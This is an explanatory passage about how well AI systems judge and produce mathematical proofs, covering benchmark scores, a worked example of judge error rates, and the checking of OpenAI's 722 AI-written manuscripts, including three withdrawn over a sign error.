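ADVANCEDMATHBENCH allows one such comparison. Between GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5 at high effort, judging clearly improved, with balanced F1 for verdicts on the same 888 proofs rising from 65.9 to 76.0. Proving scores hardly changed on undergraduate problems, from 53.0% to 53.3%, but rose from 26.7% to 46.1% on doctoral problems. A flat score on changing material could still mean that judges have stopped improving, but the score alone can't show whether they have.

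A judge may catch a smaller share of a solver's errors yet let fewer through, if the solver makes fewer errors. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions. If the solver is right half the time and the judge catches 70% of its errors, the judge accepts 60 of every 100 solutions, and 15 of those are wrong. If a better solver is right 90% of the time and the judge catches only 20% of its errors, the judge accepts 89 of every 100, and 8 of those are wrong. The better solver's accepted solutions are more reliable, but the errors left in them are harder to find.

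### Checking 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians had to check work of this kind in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel did not endorse the results.

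Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, but OpenAI warned that those without them might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a group with Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

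Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. By late November, when the Infobae article appeared, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

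The withdrawal rate is 0.4% (three of 722), but it counts only errors that people have found so far and that were serious enough for withdrawal. Human checking is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest, only one of which had a Lean proof. The release also gives little evidence of the model's ability as a judge, because OpenAI published the model's proofs but no test of its verdicts on them.

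Lean checks a formal proof but not whether it matches the written one, so that match still has to be judged. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found a mismatch in OpenAI's separate proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs.
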